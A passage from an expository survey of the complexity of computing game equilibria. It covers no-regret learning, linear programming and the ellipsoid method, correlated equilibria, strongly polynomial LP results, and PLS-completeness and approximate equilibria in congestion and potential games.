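A small change to fictitious play gives Karlin's rate in every zero-sum game. A player's regret is the difference between what the best single strategy would have earned over all rounds and what the player did earn. A no-regret algorithm makes the average regret per round go to zero against any opponent. Fictitious play does not, since an opponent who can predict the player's next move can exploit every switch. The multiplicative weights algorithm avoids this by randomising. It plays each strategy with probability proportional to a weight, which it multiplies after each round by a factor that grows with the strategy's latest payoff. With n strategies, its average regret after T rounds is at most of order √(log n / T). If both players use it in a zero-sum game, the gap of their average strategies is at most the sum of their average regrets, so about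 log(n)/ε² rounds are enough. In the game with 116 strategies per player, fictitious play needs on the order of ε^(−10) rounds. Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Kim, in *Near-Optimal No-Regret Algorithms for Zero-Sum Games*, give a more elaborate algorithm with an error of about log(T)/T. They also prove that no method can beat 1/T if the players do not know the payoff table, observe only how their own strategies perform and have limited memory. A logarithmic bound for zero-sum games therefore requires methods that use the payoff table itself, such as linear programming. In potential games, the advantage over fictitious play largely disappears. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that multiplicative weights and many related algorithms can take exponentially many rounds there, even when ε is only polynomially small.

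## Linear programming since 1979: from a logarithmic bound to an exact equilibrium

Linear programming means maximising or minimising a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Finding an equilibrium of a zero-sum game is a linear programming problem. The first polynomial-time algorithm for linear programming, from 1979, has a logarithmic bound. For zero-sum games, a sufficiently good approximation also leads to an exact equilibrium.

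### A zero-sum game as a linear program

Suppose the column player pays the row player these amounts:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | 0 |
| Bottom | 1 | 2 |

If the row player plays top with probability p, the expected payoff is 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p against left and 2(1 − p) = 2 − 2p against right. The strategy guarantees the smaller of these two numbers. To make the guarantee as large as possible, the row player solves a linear program with two variables, p and v:

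maximise v subject to v ≤ 1 + 2p, v ≤ 2 − 2p and 0 ≤ p ≤ 1.

The first limit on v rises with p and the second falls, so v is highest where they cross, at p = 1/4 and v = 3/2.

The column player has a similar program. If the column player plays left with probability q, the row player's average payoff is 3q from top and q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − q from bottom. The larger of these is smallest at q = 1/2, where both are 3/2. The row player can therefore secure an average of 3/2 and the column player can prevent the row player from averaging more, so neither gains by deviating. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that the two programs have the same optimal value in every zero-sum game with finitely many strategies.

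If each player has n strategies, the variables in the row player's linear program are n probabilities and v, and each column of the payoff table adds one inequality.

### The ellipsoid method

Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that the ellipsoid method, which extends bisection to several dimensions, solves linear programs in polynomial time. Nemirovski and David Yudin, and independently Naum Shor, had developed the method for convex problems a few years earlier.

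The method starts with an ellipsoid large enough to contain a solution and checks whether its centre satisfies the inequalities. If the centre violates one, all the points that satisfy that inequality lie on one side of a plane through the centre. If the centre satisfies them all, the slope of the objective shows which side of such a plane contains the better points. In both cases the method discards the other half of the ellipsoid, encloses the remaining half in the smallest possible ellipsoid, and repeats.

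The new ellipsoid is larger than the half it encloses, except in one dimension, where an ellipsoid is an interval and the method is ordinary bisection. In two dimensions, each step reduces the volume to about 77 percent of its previous value, and in a hundred dimensions only to 99.5 percent. In d dimensions, each step multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))), however small the ellipsoid already is. The volume therefore follows the first recurrence from the introduction, in which each step removes a fixed fraction.

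Getting from volume to error takes one more idea. Suppose the objective varies by at most V over the feasible region, the set of points that satisfy all the inequalities. Shrink a copy of this region towards the optimal point by the factor ε/V. Every point of the copy has a value within ε of the optimum, and the copy's volume is (ε/V)^d times that of the region. Once the ellipsoid is smaller than the copy, the method must have discarded some point of it. The method discards a feasible point only when the centre at that moment is at least as good, so the best centre so far is within ε of the optimum. This takes about

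2d(d + 1) · ln(V/ε)

steps, plus a number that depends on the starting ellipsoid but not on ε.

In a game with ten strategies per player, a mixed strategy has nine free probabilities, since the tenth follows from the others. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the method takes about 5,000 steps to find a strategy whose guaranteed payoff is within 2⁻⁴⁰ of the best possible. In Wang's ten-strategy game, fictitious play needs on the order of ε^(−3) rounds to get within ε, or about 10³⁶ rounds for the same accuracy, ignoring constant factors.

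### The rounding argument

The value of the game above is (3 · 2 − 0 · 1)/(3 + 2 − 0 − 1) = 6/4. The same formula holds for every two-by-two game without a pure equilibrium. The denominator is the sum of one diagonal minus the sum of the other, so if all payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to 3, its absolute value is at most 6. If there is a pure equilibrium, the value is a whole number. Two different fractions with denominators of at most 6 are at least 1/30 apart. So if an algorithm returns 1.49 with an error below 1/60, the exact value must be 3/2, the only possible value in that range.

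For larger games, the possible values come from the corners of the feasible region, because some corner always attains the optimum of these programs. At a corner, as many independent inequalities hold with equality as there are variables, so its coordinates solve a system of linear equations. By Cramer's rule, each coordinate is a ratio of two determinants.

With ten strategies per player and whole-number payoffs of k binary digits, there are eleven variables. The denominator is a sum of at most 11! products, each with at most ten payoffs as factors, so it is below 2^(10k+26). Farina and Pipis, in *Polynomial-Time Computation of Exact Φ-Equilibria in Polyhedral Games*, use the more general fact that if the inequalities have rational coefficients, the coordinates of the corners are fractions with polynomially many digits.

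Now let 2^ℓ be an upper limit on the denominators, and let r/s and t/u be the values at two corners. If they differ, then

|r/s − t/u| = |ru − st|/(su) ≥ 1/(su) ≥ 2^(−2ℓ),

because ru − st is a whole number other than zero. Write L for 2ℓ. Two corners with different values are then at least 2^(−L) apart in value, and L is polynomial in the input size.

Suppose the ellipsoid method has found a feasible point whose value is less than 2^(−L) below the optimum. We can move from this point in a direction that does not lower v and preserves every existing equality, until another inequality becomes an equality. After at most as many moves as there are variables, we reach a corner whose value is at least as high as the starting point's. The corner's value and the optimum are less than 2^(−L) apart, so they must be equal. The corner is therefore an exactly optimal strategy, and solving the column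 player's program the same way completes an exact equilibrium.

The remaining step is to reach an error just below 2^(−L). The table shows roughly what this takes for one player in the ten-strategy game.

| Binary digits per payoff | Sufficient error | Steps of the ellipsoid method | Steps with a bound of V/ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2⁻²⁵² | 33,000 | 7 × 10⁷⁸ |
| 20 | 2⁻⁴⁵² | 59,000 | 10¹⁴² |
| 40 | 2⁻⁸⁵² | 112,000 | 3 × 10²⁶⁸ |

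One could round the output of fictitious play or multiplicative weights in the same way. The rounding is fast, but an inverse-ε bound allows exponentially many steps before the output is accurate enough to round.

The ellipsoid method needs square roots, which are usually irrational. An implementation has to round them to keep the numbers short, and enlarge each ellipsoid slightly so that it does not lose a solution. For a program with m inequalities and n variables, the lecture slides *Linear Programming III* give a total on the order of mn³L operations on numbers with about L digits, where L is now the number of bits in the input. The slides add: "This is a theoretical result. Do not implement." In 1984, Narendra Karmarkar introduced an interior-point method, which moves through the inside of the feasible region and is both polynomial and fast in practice.

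### Correlated equilibria

Linear programming also works for games with more players and without the zero-sum condition, if we replace Nash equilibrium with correlated equilibrium, a weaker concept that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A mediator draws a strategy profile at random from a distribution that everyone knows, and tells each player only their own strategy. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain on average by ignoring the recommendation. For example, a traffic light shows green to one driver and red to another, and neither has a reason to disobey.

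Let x(i, s) be the probability that the mediator recommends strategy i to a certain player and the combination s to the others. Jiang and Leyton-Brown (2010), in *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games*, state the condition as one inequality for each player and each pair of strategies i and j:

Σₛ x(i, s) · [u(i, s) − u(j, s)] ≥ 0.

Here u is the player's payoff. The sum is proportional to what the player would lose on average by playing j whenever the mediator recommends i. The payoffs are fixed numbers, so the inequality is linear in the probabilities. In a mixed Nash equilibrium the players randomise independently, so the probability of a profile is the product of the players' probabilities. The conditions are therefore not linear when there are three or more players.

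Players can also approach a correlated equilibrium by learning. Suppose each player uses an algorithm that keeps the average regret for playing action i instead of action j small for every pair of actions. The frequencies of the profiles they have played then form an ε-correlated equilibrium. Farina and Pipis note that this takes a number of rounds polynomial in 1/ε, which makes the method unsuitable for high precision. With a full payoff table, linear programming and the rounding argument give an exact correlated equilibrium in polynomial time.

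The full table is often too large to write down. Thirty players with two strategies each have more than a billion profiles, although a short rule, such as "each road is slower the more drivers use it", can describe all the payoffs. The linear program has over a billion variables but only 60 inequalities of the kind above. In 2008, Christos Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden published the "Ellipsoid Against Hope" method for such games.

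Their method uses the dual program, in which variables and inequalities swap roles, giving 60 variables and over a billion inequalities. This program has a solution only if the game has no correlated equilibrium. Every finite game has one, so the search for a solution must fail, and the method collects the inequalities that make it fail. At each centre, a procedure due to Sergiu Hart and David Schmeidler finds independent mixed strategies for the players that identify a violated inequality. After polynomially many steps, the collected inequalities should contradict one another. Linear programming duality then guarantees that some weighted mixture of the corresponding strategies is a correlated equilibrium, and a small linear program finds the weights.

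Stein, Parrilo and Ozdaglar (2010), in *Exchangeable equilibria contradict exactness of the Papadimitriou-Roughgarden algorithm*, found an error in the last part of this argument. Each collected inequality is an average of many original ones, so its coefficients can have more digits. The size of the starting ellipsoid and the volume at which the method can stop both depend on the number of digits. Values that work for the original inequalities may therefore fail for the averages, and the collected inequalities may have a solution after all, far outside the starting ellipsoid.

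In their counterexample, three players each choose 0 or 1, and all of them receive the sum of the three numbers, unless everyone chooses 1, in which case they receive nothing. From a symmetric start, the algorithm treats identical players identically. The only correlated equilibrium of the form it can then produce has each player choose 0 with probability 1 − 1/√3, about 0.42. This number is irrational, so an algorithm that computes with fractions can approach it but never reach it. The game has simple exact equilibria, such as two players choosing 1 and the third choosing 0, but they are not symmetric.

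Stein and colleagues partly repaired the method, so that it finds an ε-correlated equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the game's description and log(1/ε). For a short time, the problem had a logarithmic bound but no accepted exact algorithm. Rounding an approximate solution to an exact one requires an exact solution of the right form with short fractions, and the counterexample has none.

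Jiang and Leyton-Brown solved the problem by collecting original inequalities instead of averages. At each centre they start from the same mixed strategies, for which a certain expected value is zero, and fix the players' choices one at a time. The expected value is an average over a player's strategies, so each player in turn has at least one strategy that keeps it from becoming negative. Once all the choices are fixed, the resulting profile corresponds to a single original inequality that the centre violates. The coefficients stay short, and the usual analysis of the ellipsoid method applies. The algorithm finds an exact correlated equilibrium that uses only polynomially many profiles. It runs in polynomial time if there is a fast way to compute expected payoffs, as in congestion games and polymatrix games.

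In 2024, Farina and Pipis extended the approach to games played move by move on a tree. They write the search as a zero-sum game between two artificial players, and at each step their algorithm needs only a reply that earns at least the value of that game. They show that such a reply can be easy to compute even where finding a best response is NP-hard.

### Weakly and strongly polynomial time

In the table of ellipsoid steps, doubling the number of digits in the payoffs almost doubles the number of steps. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, describes this as characteristic of a weakly polynomial method, where longer numbers make each operation slower and also increase the number of operations. Gaussian elimination, by contrast, solves n linear equations in about n³ operations, however many digits the coefficients have. A strongly polynomial algorithm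 must also have a bound on its number of operations that doesn't depend on the number of digits, and its intermediate results must stay short.

The ninth problem on Stephen Smale's 1998 list for the next century is whether linear programming has a strongly polynomial algorithm. Researchers solved special cases first. In *A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs*, Dadush, Koh and colleagues (2023) gave one for programs with at most two nonzero coefficients in each row or in each column. These programs include important network flow problems but few games, because a full payoff table puts every probability into every inequality.

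Xavier Allamigeon, Stéphane Gaubert and Nicolas Vandame proved in 2022 that no interior-point method of the standard barrier type is strongly polynomial. *Interior point methods are not worse than simplex* gives an interior-point method whose number of steps does not depend on the number of digits in the input, but the bound is exponential in the number of variables.

Natura (February 2026) proved in *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* that a short route exists between any two corners if it may cut through the interior in certain directions called circuits. The route takes at most order m² log m moves, where m is the number of constraints. An algorithm that could find routes of this length to an optimal corner would solve Smale's problem, but a proof that a route exists does not provide a way to choose its directions.

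OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming on 24 November 2026. An internal AI model produced the work, according to *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026). The algorithm is deterministic, so its bound does not depend on random choices. Lean has checked the paper's key results. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) lists the algorithm alongside a polynomial-time algorithm for perfect-information stochastic games, another type of zero-sum game.

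Zero-sum games were already solvable in polynomial time, but the new algorithm's bound on the number of operations does not depend on how many digits the payoffs have. For a game with a hundred strategies per player, the bound is the same whether the payoffs have three digits or three thousand, although each operation takes longer on longer numbers. The bound also does not depend on ε, and the algorithm does not need a gap of 2^(−L) between possible values.

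This matters most when payoffs are real numbers such as √2 or π, which Smale's question includes. The rounding argument then gives no limit on how close two different corner values can be. Finding an equilibrium of such a game now takes polynomially many steps, if each exact operation on real numbers counts as one step.

The same benefit applies to correlated equilibria when the input is the full payoff table. It does not extend directly to the thirty-player game with a short description, because the number of operations is polynomial in the number of variables, and that game has more than a billion variables.

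### Algorithms that move from corner to corner

The simplex method, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947, predates the ellipsoid method and is still widely used. It starts at a corner of the feasible region and repeatedly moves along an edge to a neighbouring corner that is at least as good, until no edge leads to a better one. Each point it visits is an exact corner, so the analysis involves no ε, only the number of corners visited. For decades, researchers sought a rule for choosing the next edge that would keep this number polynomial.

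Another of OpenAI's results from 24 November rules out every such rule. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that a path of polynomially many edges connects any two corners of a polyhedron. OpenAI disproved it with a family of polyhedra in which the shortest path between some corners is longer than any polynomial in the number of faces. As Huiberts explains, a simplex method that visits only exact corners of the original region therefore cannot run in polynomial time, let alone strongly polynomial time, even if it always chooses the best possible edge.

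Huiberts expects the construction to have little practical effect. Its smallest polyhedron has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, and real implementations often shift the inequalities slightly, so they do not stay on the original polyhedron's corners. Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that simplex methods with such shifts can run in polynomial time.

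## Potential games and the class PLS, 1988 to 2008

Like the simplex method, best-response dynamics in a potential game improves a single function with each move and stops when no neighbouring profile is better. With finitely many strategies it cannot cycle, so it ends at a pure equilibrium. If the payoffs are whole numbers, the number of moves has a simple but only pseudo-polynomial bound. Whether another method can find a pure equilibrium in polynomial time is a question about the class PLS, which complexity theorists introduced in 1988.

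### Rosenthal's potential

Robert Rosenthal introduced congestion games in 1973. Each player chooses a set of resources, such as the roads along a route. The delay on each resource depends on how many players use it and never falls as that number rises. A player's cost is the sum of the delays on the resources they use.

*The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria* (Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar, 2004) gives an example in which three drivers, A, B and C, travel from S to T on five one-way roads.

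| Road | Delay with one driver | With two | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to X | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| X to T | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| X to Y | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| S to Y | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Y to T | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose A drives through X and then Y, B only through X, and C only through Y. C shares the last road with A, and C's cost is 4 + 5 = 9. The route through X would cost C 5 + 3 = 8, so C switches. A's cost is now 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, and A can reduce it to 4 + 1 = 5 by taking the route C has just left. After A's switch, no driver can do better by changing routes.

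Rosenthal proved that such moves always come to an end. His potential adds up the delays on each resource as if its users had arrived one at a time:

Φ(s) = Σₑ [dₑ(1) + dₑ(2) + … + dₑ(nₑ)].

Here dₑ(j) is the delay on resource e with j users, and nₑ is the number of users of e in profile s. In the example, the potential starts at (2 + 3) + 2 + 1 + 4 + (1 + 5) = 18. C's switch lowers it to 17, and A's then lowers it to 15. These reductions of 1 and 2 equal the delays that C and A save by switching.

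This holds in every congestion game. The potential does not depend on the order of arrival, so we can treat the player who moves as the last to arrive everywhere. When that player leaves a resource with nₑ users, the sum loses its last term, dₑ(nₑ), which is the delay the player had there. Joining a resource adds a new last term, which is the delay the player will have. Resources that belong to both the old and the new strategy do not change. If cᵢ is the player's cost and s′ the new profile, then

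Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = cᵢ(s′) − cᵢ(s).

The potential is different from the players' total cost. When C switches, C's cost falls by 1, A's falls by 2 and B's rises by 3, so the total stays at 23 while the potential falls.

Rosenthal's function is an exact potential, because it changes by the same amount as the mover's cost. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley proved in 1996 that every finite game with an exact potential is equivalent to a congestion game. An ordinal potential only has to change in the same direction as the mover's payoff. For example, suppose that people choose between two parties, and a relationship is satisfied when friends are in the same party or enemies are in different ones. Each person receives 1 if their satisfied relationships outweigh the rest, and −1 if not. An improving move always raises the mover's payoff by 2, but it can raise the total strength of the satisfied relationships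 by any positive amount. A still weaker kind, the best-response potential, has to improve only when a player switches to a best response, so other improving moves may cycle.

### A bound from the range of the potential

If all delays are whole numbers, each improving move lowers Rosenthal's potential by at least 1. The number of moves is therefore at most the difference between the potential's highest and lowest values. With n players, m resources and delays from 0 to D, this is at most n · m · D. The bound is pseudo-polynomial because D takes only about log₂ D bits to write down.

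The same argument gives an inverse-ε bound. If players move only when they gain more than ε, they make fewer than n · m · D/ε moves. With whole-number delays, any ε below 1 gives an exact equilibrium. If we rescale the delays to lie between 0 and 1, this threshold becomes 1/D, which shrinks exponentially with the number of digits in D.

A simple case is the cut game, which Awerbuch, Azar and colleagues describe in *Fast Convergence to Nearly Optimal Solutions in Potential Games*. Players are connected by weighted links. Each player chooses one of two sides and receives the total weight of their links to players on the other side. The cut is the total weight of all links between the two sides. A player who switches sides affects only their own links, so the cut changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. The cut is therefore an exact potential, which players' improving moves increase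 rather than decrease.

Take three players with link weights ab = 1, bc = 2 and ac = 4, and start with everyone on one side.

| Player who moves | Sides afterwards | Cut |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | a, b and c together | 0 |
| b | a and c against b | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| c | a against b and c | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| b | a and b against c | 2 + 4 = 6 |

Nobody can gain after the third move. The cut cannot exceed the total weight of 7, so the bound allows seven moves. Doubling the weights adds one binary digit to each and doubles the bound to 14, but the players still make three moves. Three players can never make more than three moves, because there are only four ways to divide them between two interchangeable sides. With n players there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, so an exponentially long path needs many players.

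Long paths also need large weights. Scheder and Tantow (2025) note in *Lexicographic PLS-complete problems* that if every link counts equally, the number of moves is at most the number of links. Having only a few different weights also keeps the paths short. Suppose fifty links have one weight and fifty have another. The cut's value depends only on how many links of each kind it contains, so it has at most 51 · 51 = 2,601 possible values, even if the weights have a thousand digits. Ganian, Hoang and colleagues prove a stronger result in *A Parameterized-Complexity Framework for Finding Local Optima* for problems in which each step swaps a bounded number of items. In these problems, the number of different weights affects the running time only through a separate factor and does not change the degree of the polynomial.

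Sometimes an equilibrium can be found quickly even when the weights are very large. The weights 1, 2 and 4 in the triangle are powers of two, so each exceeds the sum of all smaller ones. In such a game, one can go through the links from heaviest to lightest and separate the two players whenever earlier choices allow it. In the triangle, this separates a from c and then b from c, which again gives a cut of 6. Scheder and Tantow point out that this method finds the largest possible cut in polynomial time. The largest cut is always an equilibrium, so the method finds an equilibrium without following the players' moves.

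### Local search and PLS

Local search is a common optimisation method that improves a solution by small changes. For example, it can shorten a tour of many cities by replacing two legs at a time until it reaches a local optimum, a tour that no such exchange shortens. Local search programs usually found local optima quickly, but for many problems nobody could prove that they always would. *How Easy Is Local Search?* (Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, 1988) defined the class PLS, short for "polynomial-time local search", to study such problems.

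A problem belongs to PLS if it has three polynomial-time algorithms:

- one that produces a starting solution;
- one that checks whether a proposed solution is allowed and computes its value;
- one that finds a better neighbouring solution or reports that there is none.

In the cut game, the first algorithm can put everyone on one side, the second adds up the weights of the links between the sides, and the third tries switching each player in turn. In a congestion game on a network, a driver may have exponentially many routes, but the third algorithm can find the best one with a shortest-path computation. Each step is therefore fast in both games, but the number of steps can be exponential.

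The task is to find any local optimum, not necessarily the one that local search would reach from a given start. Johnson and colleagues illustrate the difference with an artificial problem. They number the 2ⁿ truth assignments for a logical formula with n variables from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. The only neighbour of assignment s is s − 1, and the cost of s is 0 if it satisfies the formula and s otherwise. If assignment 0 does not satisfy the formula, local search from 2ⁿ − 1 counts down to the first satisfying assignment, or to 0 if there is none, so predicting where it stops is NP-hard. But 0 is always a local optimum, and an algorithm can return it immediately.

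Johnson and colleagues compare problems in PLS using reductions. A reduction from one problem to another uses one polynomial-time translation to turn each instance of the first problem into an instance of the second, and another to turn local optima of the new instance back into local optima of the original. A problem in PLS is PLS-complete if every problem in the class reduces to it, so a polynomial-time algorithm for any PLS-complete problem would give one for every problem in PLS.

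FLIP was the first problem shown to be complete for PLS. Its input is a logical circuit that reads a string of bits and outputs a binary number. The task is to find a string whose output cannot be lowered by changing any single bit. A circuit can carry out any fast computation, so FLIP can imitate the three algorithms that define any other problem in PLS.

### Which potential games are PLS-complete

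Johnson and colleagues doubted that problems with very simple steps, such as exchanging one pair of nodes in a network, could be PLS-complete. Checking for a local optimum in such problems takes little more than addition and comparison, and they conjectured that in a PLS-complete problem this check must be among the hardest tasks in polynomial time. In *Simple Local Search Problems That Are Hard to Solve*, Yannakakis and Schaffer (1991) proved that the cut game is PLS-complete, although each step moves only one player. The game remains PLS-complete even if no player has more than five links, but with at most three links per player, every improvement path has polynomial length.

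The cut game converts easily to a congestion game. For each link of weight w, create a left resource and a right resource, each with no delay for one user and a delay of w for two. Each player uses the resources for their side from all their links. A player's cost is then the total weight of their links to players on the same side, so the two games have the same equilibria. Rosenthal's potential equals the total weight minus the cut, and in the triangle it falls from 7 to 4, then 2, then 1. Fabrikant and colleagues used the same idea, with groups of up to three players instead of pairs, to prove that finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game is PLS-complete.

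They also determined what happens when the players have the same options or when the resources form a network:

| | Players can have different options | All players have the same options |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary sets of resources | PLS-complete | PLS-complete |
| Routes through a network | PLS-complete | polynomial time |

Giving all players the same strategies does not make an equilibrium easier to find when the strategy sets are arbitrary, because any congestion game can be made symmetric. The conversion adds a resource for each original player and includes it in all of that player's strategies. This resource has no delay with one user and an enormous delay with two. Every player can then choose from the combined list of strategies, and in equilibrium exactly one player takes each original role.

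When all drivers on a network share a start and a destination, minimising Rosenthal's potential becomes a standard flow problem. This problem replaces each road with n parallel lanes, where n is the number of drivers. Each lane holds one driver, and the lanes cost d(1), d(2), ..., d(n). The cheapest way to send n drivers through the network fills the cheaper lanes first, so its cost is the lowest potential. Polynomial-time algorithms can find such a flow, and an assignment with the lowest potential is always an equilibrium. In the example with three drivers, the cheapest flow sends two through X and one through Y at a cost of 15, which is the equilibrium they reached on their own. The method fails when drivers have different destinations, because the flow must also take each driver to the right one.

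Heiner Ackermann, Heiko Röglin and Berthold Vöcking extended these results in *On the Impact of Combinatorial Structure on Congestion Games* (2006, journal version 2008). They proved that network congestion games remain PLS-complete when every delay is a linear function of the number of users. The construction from the cut game already shows this for games in which strategies can be arbitrary sets of resources. If the delay with x users is w · x, each link gives a player a fixed delay of w, which does not affect the player's choice, and another w if the player at the other end is on the same side.

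Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking also asked when best-response dynamics converge quickly. Suppose each of n players uses exactly one of m servers. A player who considers switching compares two delays, so only their order matters. There are at most n · m different delays, and we can replace each with its rank from smallest to largest. The same moves remain improvements, but Rosenthal's potential is now at most n²m. With five servers, ten players therefore make at most 500 moves, however large the original delays are.

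This argument fails for routes because a driver compares sums of delays, and the order of the individual delays does not determine the order of the sums. The argument does extend to matroids, a type of set system in which a player can reach a best response by swapping one resource at a time for a better one. For example, each player might build a spanning tree, which is a set of links that connects all the nodes of a network without forming a loop. In matroid games, every sequence of best responses has polynomial length.

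### Exponentially long paths

PLS-completeness alone does not establish how long best-response dynamics takes. Some games have exponentially long improvement paths, and the proof needs no unproved assumption.

A FLIP circuit shows how such paths arise. A Gray code lists all strings of k bits so that each differs from the next in only one place, such as 00, 01, 11, 10 for k = 2. Now write every bit twice, and change the two copies one after the other:

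0000, 0010, 0011, 1011, 1111, 1101, 1100.

Each string on this path differs in one bit from the strings just before and after it, and in at least two bits from every other string on the path. Let the circuit output the number of remaining steps for strings on the path, and a larger number for all other strings. Starting from 0000, local search has only one way to lower the output at each step, so it must follow the whole path. With k pairs of bits, the path has 2 · (2ᵏ − 1) steps, or about two million for twenty pairs. Yet we can write down its last string directly, because this Gray code always ends with a one followed by zeros.

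Yannakakis and Schaffer used "tight" reductions, which do not create shortcuts, to show that long paths also occur in cut games. Some cut games have starting profiles from which every improvement path to an equilibrium is exponentially long. Each player has only two options, so every improving move is a best response, and the paths are exponentially long whatever rule chooses the next mover. Fabrikant and colleagues proved the same for all three PLS-complete types of congestion game in the table. They also showed that finding an equilibrium the players can reach from a given profile is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory. This is probably much harder than finding an arbitrary equilibrium.

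Even a short improvement path can be hard to find. If a path has ℓ steps and there are n possible changes at each step, trying every sequence takes about n^ℓ operations. Ganian and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption, no algorithm can find an improvement path for FLIP-type circuits with weighted outputs in time f(ℓ) times a fixed power of the input size, where ℓ is the distance to the nearest local optimum.

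### Why a fast algorithm is unlikely

A problem with long local search paths may still have a fast algorithm. Linear programming is in PLS if we treat the corners of the feasible region as solutions and adjacent corners as neighbours. Johnson and colleagues noted that, under most rules for choosing the next corner, the simplex method takes exponentially many steps on some specially built examples, but that the ellipsoid method finds an optimal corner in polynomial time.

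The claim that no polynomial-time algorithm finds pure equilibria in all congestion games depends on the belief that some PLS problems have no such algorithm. The main evidence for this belief is that nobody has found a general polynomial-time method for finding local optima. Johnson and colleagues argued that such a method would have to be at least as clever as the ellipsoid method, because it would also solve linear programs. Because solutions to PLS problems are easy to check, a proof that no such method exists would imply P ≠ NP, which is still unproved.

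We also cannot expect to support the belief by proving that PLS-complete problems are NP-hard, because this would imply that NP equals co-NP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. Most complexity theorists think that the two classes differ. To see the implication, suppose that finding local optima allowed us to decide whether a logical formula has a satisfying assignment. Every instance of a PLS problem has a local optimum that we can check quickly, so for a formula without a satisfying assignment, the record of the computation would be a short proof that none exists.

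### Completeness results from 2025 and 2026

Weights that are powers of two make the cut game easy, but not every local search problem. Consider the problem of satisfying logical clauses with weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on by changing one variable at a time. Scheder and Tantow proved that finding a local optimum is PLS-complete even if each clause has at most four variables. They used this result to show that finding even an approximate equilibrium is PLS-complete in congestion games with two strategies per player and at most four users per resource.

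Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation Design*, study a platform that divides a budget B among the creators who decide to contribute. If S is the set of contributors and v(S) their joint value, each receives B times the fraction of v(S) that would disappear without them. A creator with cost cᵢ < B gains by joining S exactly when

(1 − cᵢ/B) · v(S with i) > v(S).

It follows that the product of v(S) and the factors 1 − cᵢ/B, taken over every contributor i, rises with each improving move as long as v(S) is positive. This product is an ordinal potential, so a pure equilibrium exists. Finding one is PLS-complete, by a reduction from the cut game, and some improvement paths are exponentially long. A pseudo-polynomial bound holds if the joint value is the sum of the creators' individual values.

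A perfect equilibrium is a stricter type of Nash equilibrium that must remain reasonable when players occasionally choose a strategy by mistake. In *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games*, Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues (2026) prove that finding a pure perfect equilibrium is also PLS-complete in potential games with short descriptions. The problem takes polynomial time in network games where all players share a start and destination, and in matroid games where all players have the same options. In some games, best responses reach a Nash equilibrium after polynomially many moves but need exponentially many to reach a perfect one, and in other games the reverse is true. For mixed equilibria the relevant class is CLS, and *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (2026) proves that finding one is CLS-complete in network congestion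 games with linear delays.

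## Approximate equilibria in congestion games, 2004 to 2011

Because finding an exact pure equilibrium of a congestion game is PLS-complete, researchers turned to approximate equilibria. In some congestion games, players who ignore small gains reach an approximate equilibrium in polynomially many moves, even from profiles that are exponentially many moves away from any exact one. In others, an approximate equilibrium is as hard to find as an exact one. Which case applies depends on the delay functions, whether all players have the same options, and how one measures the error.

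### Additive and relative gains

As the previous section showed, players who move only when they gain more than ε make fewer moves than the range of Rosenthal's potential divided by ε. This bound is exponential in the number of digits of the delays and of ε.

Now suppose that each move lowers the potential by at least a fraction ε of its current value. If the potential starts at Φ₀ and its lowest possible value is Φ* > 0, the number of moves is at most about

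(1/ε) · ln(Φ₀/Φ*).

This is the first recurrence from the introduction with q = ε. The bound is now logarithmic in the size of the potential, but it still has a factor of 1/ε outside the logarithm. The table shows both bounds for a potential that falls to 1.

| Starting potential | Moves that gain at least 1 | Moves that remove at least 1% | Moves that remove at least a fraction 2⁻⁴⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
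| 2²⁰ | 10⁶ | 1,400 | 1.5 × 10¹³ |
| 2⁴⁰ | 10¹² | 2,800 | 3 × 10¹³ |
| 2⁸⁰ | 10²⁴ | 5,500 | 6 × 10¹³ |

Doubling the number of digits in the potential squares the bound for additive error but only doubles the bounds for relative error. The relative bounds still allow trillions of moves when the error is written with forty binary digits.

The relative bound applies only if each move removes a fraction of the whole potential. A player whose cost is a tiny part of the potential cannot do this, even by reducing that cost to zero.

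### Approximate local optima

Orlin, Punnen and Schulz (2004), in *Approximate Local Search in Combinatorial Optimization*, call a solution an ε-local optimum if its total cost is at most 1 + ε times that of any neighbour. Their algorithm finds one in time polynomial in the input size and 1/ε. It works for problems in which each solution is a set of items with whole-number costs, and in which a polynomial-time routine finds a better neighbour whenever one exists. Rosenthal's potential has this form if we treat the j-th place on each resource e as an item with cost dₑ(j).

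The simplest rule, accepting only neighbours that are better by a fraction ε, can fail. A solution can have exponentially many neighbours, and the routine may return one that is only slightly better even when a much better one exists.

Orlin and colleagues solve this problem by rounding, as in the approximation scheme for knapsack. Suppose that a solution has at most n items and currently costs K. The algorithm rounds the cost of every item up to a multiple of

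q = εK/(2n(1 + ε))

and runs ordinary local search with the rounded costs. Each step lowers the rounded total by at least q, so after roughly n/ε steps, either the search has stopped or the true cost has fallen to K/2. In the second case, the algorithm rounds the original costs again, using the new, smaller K. The cost can halve only about log₂ K₀ times, where K₀ is the starting cost, so the total is about (n/ε) · log₂ K₀ steps. With a hundred items, a starting cost of 2⁴⁰ and an ε of one percent, that is about 400,000 steps.

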